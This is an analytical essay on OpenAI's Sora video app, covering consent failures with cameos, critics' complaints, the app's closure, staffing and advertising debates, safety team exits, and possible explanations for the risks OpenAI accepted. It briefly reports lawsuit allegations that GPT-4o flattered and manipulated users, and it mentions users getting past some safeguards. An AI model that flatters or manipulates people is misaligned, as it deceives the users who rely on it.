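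The most telling evidence came from reports, cited by Branch, that users had put women's cameos into fetish videos. The videos contained no nudity, so they fell outside the usual complaint about fake pornography. The women had agreed to let other people use their faces, but not in scenes like these. OpenAI let them delete the clips afterwards, and by March it offered an optional setting that limited embarrassing scenes and major changes to a person's appearance, but both remedies left it to the person in the video to act. A safer design would have turned the stricter setting on by default and let people like Altman, who enjoyed the jokes, turn it off.

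Branch overstated parts of the case. He called the safeguards "non-existent in practice", but some work well, even though users can get past others. He also had much better evidence about Sora than about a pattern in OpenAI's general conduct. Apart from the complaints about Sora, his evidence for that pattern was mainly a 2024 warning from company insiders about a reckless race and an open letter about OpenAI's nonprofit structure.

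Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, reported a possible second example. Seven new lawsuits alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, too early and despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated users. Public Citizen wasn't involved in the suits, but Branch saw a parallel. If a court finds the allegations true, they would support the charge of a pattern far better than anything in the letter, because they describe managers who went ahead despite a warning.

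OpenAI didn't immediately respond when Ortutay and O'Brien asked about the letter, and it didn't withdraw the app. It responded to complaints from Japanese publishers and studios by saying it was engaging with rights holders and learning from how people used Sora 2. Branch thought this approach favored the powerful. He said of the October agreements, "That's all well and good if you're famous." He argued that many of the problems involved design choices OpenAI could have made before the release.

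### What the closure left behind

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, wasn't sorry to see the app go when OpenAI announced its closure in March. Gregory told Field that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm. Gregory said Sora had "normalized" a world in which people are unsure whether what they see is real, or whether it is a joke or footage of a war, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

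The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which reproduced the interview, called this a criticism of the lack of redress, and that description fits. Closing an app stops people from making new clips with it but doesn't help anyone whose face is already in a fake video on another site. OpenAI had provided ways to report and delete clips, but it doesn't seem to have offered compensation or help with copies elsewhere.

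Gregory was partly wrong about the reasons for change. OpenAI had changed its rules in October because people complained, and had tightened protections for children by the day before it announced the closure. But OpenAI responded fastest to complaints from estates, studios and unions, whose goodwill mattered to its business. It is also hard to know how much of the lost trust to blame on Sora, since other companies were releasing realistic video models at the same time.

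### Meta veterans and advertising

Many employees were already worried that OpenAI was turning into Meta when Sora came out. In October 2025, The Information found about 630 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn who had previously worked at Meta, roughly a fifth of the staff. Fidji Simo, a former head of Facebook, had told staff at her first company-wide meeting as head of applications that she didn't want to repeat her time at Meta.

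Parekh (2025), in *AI*, quoted much of the rest of the report. Earlier in 2025, an employee-led task force had surveyed staff about whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, then widened the question to big technology companies. In 2024 Kevin Weil, another Meta veteran and then OpenAI's product chief, had written a long memo about getting ChatGPT to a billion weekly users. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, disliked the emphasis on numbers, according to a former employee. The disagreement over growth therefore began at least a year before the Sora app launched.

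The number of people OpenAI has hired from Meta is weak evidence about its priorities. Meta has around 75,000 employees, and few other companies have trained people to run products as large as Meta's. Some of the hires also came to OpenAI to do quite different work. For example, Chloé Bakalar, previously Meta's chief ethicist, joined as OpenAI's ethics lead in August 2025.

The report's account of the reaction to Sora is much more direct evidence. Two current employees said that colleagues had questioned the app in company-wide meetings and on Slack. Some doubted that it was the right direction for OpenAI, and others worried that the company couldn't moderate comments and messages. Altman replied on Slack that Sora didn't necessarily further OpenAI's goal of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intellect. But he thought people would still want fun, lighthearted content in a world with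 superintelligence.

This is a franker defense than the one Altman gave a16z a few weeks later, when he said that video models might matter more to AGI than people expected. The two statements are compatible, since he could have thought the research was promising and the app was mostly fun. But if the Slack message is accurate, he approved the app knowing that it might do nothing for OpenAI's main goal. The message also doesn't seem to address the practical worry about moderation.

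Employees were also arguing about advertising. In 2024 Altman had called it a "last resort", but by October 2025 he found ads "somewhat distasteful but not a nonstarter". The company had learned from focus groups that some users already assumed sponsors influenced ChatGPT's answers, and some employees used this as an argument for selling ads, though it could also be read as a warning. Axios' *Meta and OpenAI lean into social AI video* (2025) suggested that OpenAI might follow Meta's path because it needed to cover the enormous cost of generating video.

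According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, The Information also reported that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training, the stage at which OpenAI adjusts how a trained model behaves, even though the company supposedly kept research separate from the rest of its work. The claim is about ChatGPT, not Sora's feed, but it matters more for safety than the hiring figures because, if it is true, commercial goals were affecting how the models themselves behaved.

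OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years there working on how to build and price models and on early safety policies, resigned on 9 February (date inferred from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026). In a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, Hitzig wrote that ads aren't immoral and can help pay for expensive technology. But she objected that people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden motive. She expected OpenAI to follow its own rules at first, but thought advertising would give it strong reasons to override them later. She pointed out that Facebook had once promised users a vote on policy changes and then dropped it.

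Hitzig didn't mention Sora, and the app never carried ads, but she had worked on OpenAI's pricing, and her forecast is almost the same as the one critics made about Sora's feed. She also rejected the idea that a company has to choose between ads and shutting out people who can't pay. She suggested that businesses that use AI to replace expensive labor could pay a surcharge to cover free access for everyone else, as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural phone service. If OpenAI did need ads, she wanted a board that included independent experts and users' representatives and had binding power over personal data.

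### Researchers who left

Many researchers complained about money and chips, not safety. In February 2026 the Financial Times interviewed ten current and former employees for an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). They said OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing power, and those who weren't working on language models often got too little or none.

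The article names three people who left, for quite different reasons:

- Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, wanted to study models that keep learning from new data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought language models more promising.
- Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. Two people familiar with the move said OpenAI had given Vallone an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were growing attached to ChatGPT.
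- Tom Cunningham, an economist, had suggested that OpenAI was straying from impartial research into work that promoted the company.

Vallone's case is the most relevant to safety, but it concerns ChatGPT, and Vallone didn't comment. Tworek's was mainly a scientific disagreement. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account entirely and said long-term research still received most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

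According to the same article, the team behind Sora also felt neglected and short of resources, which complicates the critics' account. The Wall Street Journal later reported that other researchers were surprised by how many chips Sora had. Both reports can be true if most of those chips were generating clips for the public and few were left for experiments. In that case, the app was taking chips from video research as well as from other teams.

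### The mission alignment team

OpenAI created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission. In February 2026, while the Sora app was still running, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams. The former head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Achiam said the new role still served the mission (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*).

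Losing the team was terrible symbolism, but its practical importance is hard to judge. Seven people couldn't have overseen a company of 3,000, and no one has reported that the team reviewed Sora or had any power to stop it. If it had no such power, losing it changed little about product decisions. That would also suggest that the team, despite its name, had never done much to safeguard OpenAI's mission.

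The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported that Achiam, Bakalar and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left in the summer. Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to a person familiar with the role. OpenAI responded that ethics wasn't the responsibility of one person or team, and Bakalar had said much the same at a conference. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) placed these exits among wider changes before the company's initial public offering. The departures as a whole don't show that commerce had driven out safety, because commercial leaders were leaving too. Weil and Peebles announced their departures in April and Simo stepped down in July, according to Fortune (2026).

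OpenAI also reassigned responsibility for safety on the day it announced Sora's closure. Axios, citing The Information, reported that oversight of safety would pass from Altman to Chen, and security to Greg Brockman, so that Altman could focus on raising capital and securing computing power. Chen also led research, so the same person now had to make the models more capable and decide whether they were safe enough, though he may have had more time for safety than Altman did.

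### Why OpenAI accepted the risks

Public Citizen argued that OpenAI put commerce ahead of safety. If so, managers would have refused protections because they would slow growth, and OpenAI would have acted fastest when a problem threatened its business. The October agreements fit this explanation quite well, since studios and famous families got results while Branch was still complaining in November about the treatment of ordinary women. Employees' doubts about moderation fit too, although no one has reported that safety staff asked for a delay. The limits on teenagers' scrolling and the strict self-harm filter count against it, though a purely commercial company might still have adopted both as cheap protection against lawsuits.

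OpenAI may instead have treated social harms as correctable and kept most of its caution for catastrophic ones. If so, we would expect it to release Sora with known gaps and fix them quickly, but to slow down when a model might cause a disaster, even if that hurt its business. Altman's remark about missteps fits this explanation closely. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it was taking "an iterative approach to safety", and didn't mention its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to assess catastrophic risks.

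OpenAI behaved very differently in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Slowing an important model just before selling shares is costly, so this is good evidence that OpenAI sometimes put safety first.

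The Astra decision is weaker evidence about September 2025, because OpenAI made it ten months after Sora's launch and shortly after its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company may have become more careful by then. The Financial Times also reported that at the end of July OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). If the report is right, even work on catastrophic risk was less protected from commercial pressure than this explanation requires.

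Competition with Meta could also have hurried the launch, since Meta released Vibes five days before Sora came out. The Sora team had been building its app since early July, so the release of Vibes can't have prompted the project, but OpenAI might have heard about Meta's plans earlier or brought its own launch forward when Vibes appeared. One former employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because rivals could pull ahead, but that comment was about language models. Competition was decisive only if OpenAI would have waited longer or tested more without Meta's app, and there is no public evidence that it would have.

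The distinction between correctable and catastrophic harm best explains the public record, including the gaps at launch, the speed of the fixes and the later caution with Astra. The explanation based on competition relies mostly on dates. But the distinction is also convenient for a company that wants to launch quickly, and OpenAI may have classed the harms as correctable partly because preventing them would have meant losing users. The harm from a clip of a woman in a fetish scene is hard to correct once strangers have copied it.

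Internal records could test this much better than the public evidence can:

| Explanation | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| Commerce outranked safety | Messages in which managers rejected a specific protection because it would reduce sign-ups or use |
| OpenAI treated social harms as correctable | A review before launch that listed the likely harms, with a plan and a deadline for fixing each one |
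| Competition set the pace | Schedules showing that OpenAI moved the launch forward, or cut testing, after learning about Vibes |

The records could support more than one explanation. If managers cut two weeks of testing because of Vibes, both competition and commerce would have outweighed safety. If a review listed deepfakes of dead celebrities as a likely problem, it would show that OpenAI had foreseen the problem, but not whether the company delayed the fix on principle or to attract users.

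The minutes of the board's Safety and Security Committee would be especially useful. The committee has had the power to delay launches over safety concerns since 2024, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. If it examined Sora 2 and asked for more time, the minutes would show how managers replied. If it never discussed the app, OpenAI probably didn't regard social harms as the committee's business. Minutes from September 2025 would also be more reliable than anyone's memory now, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know how Sora would turn out.
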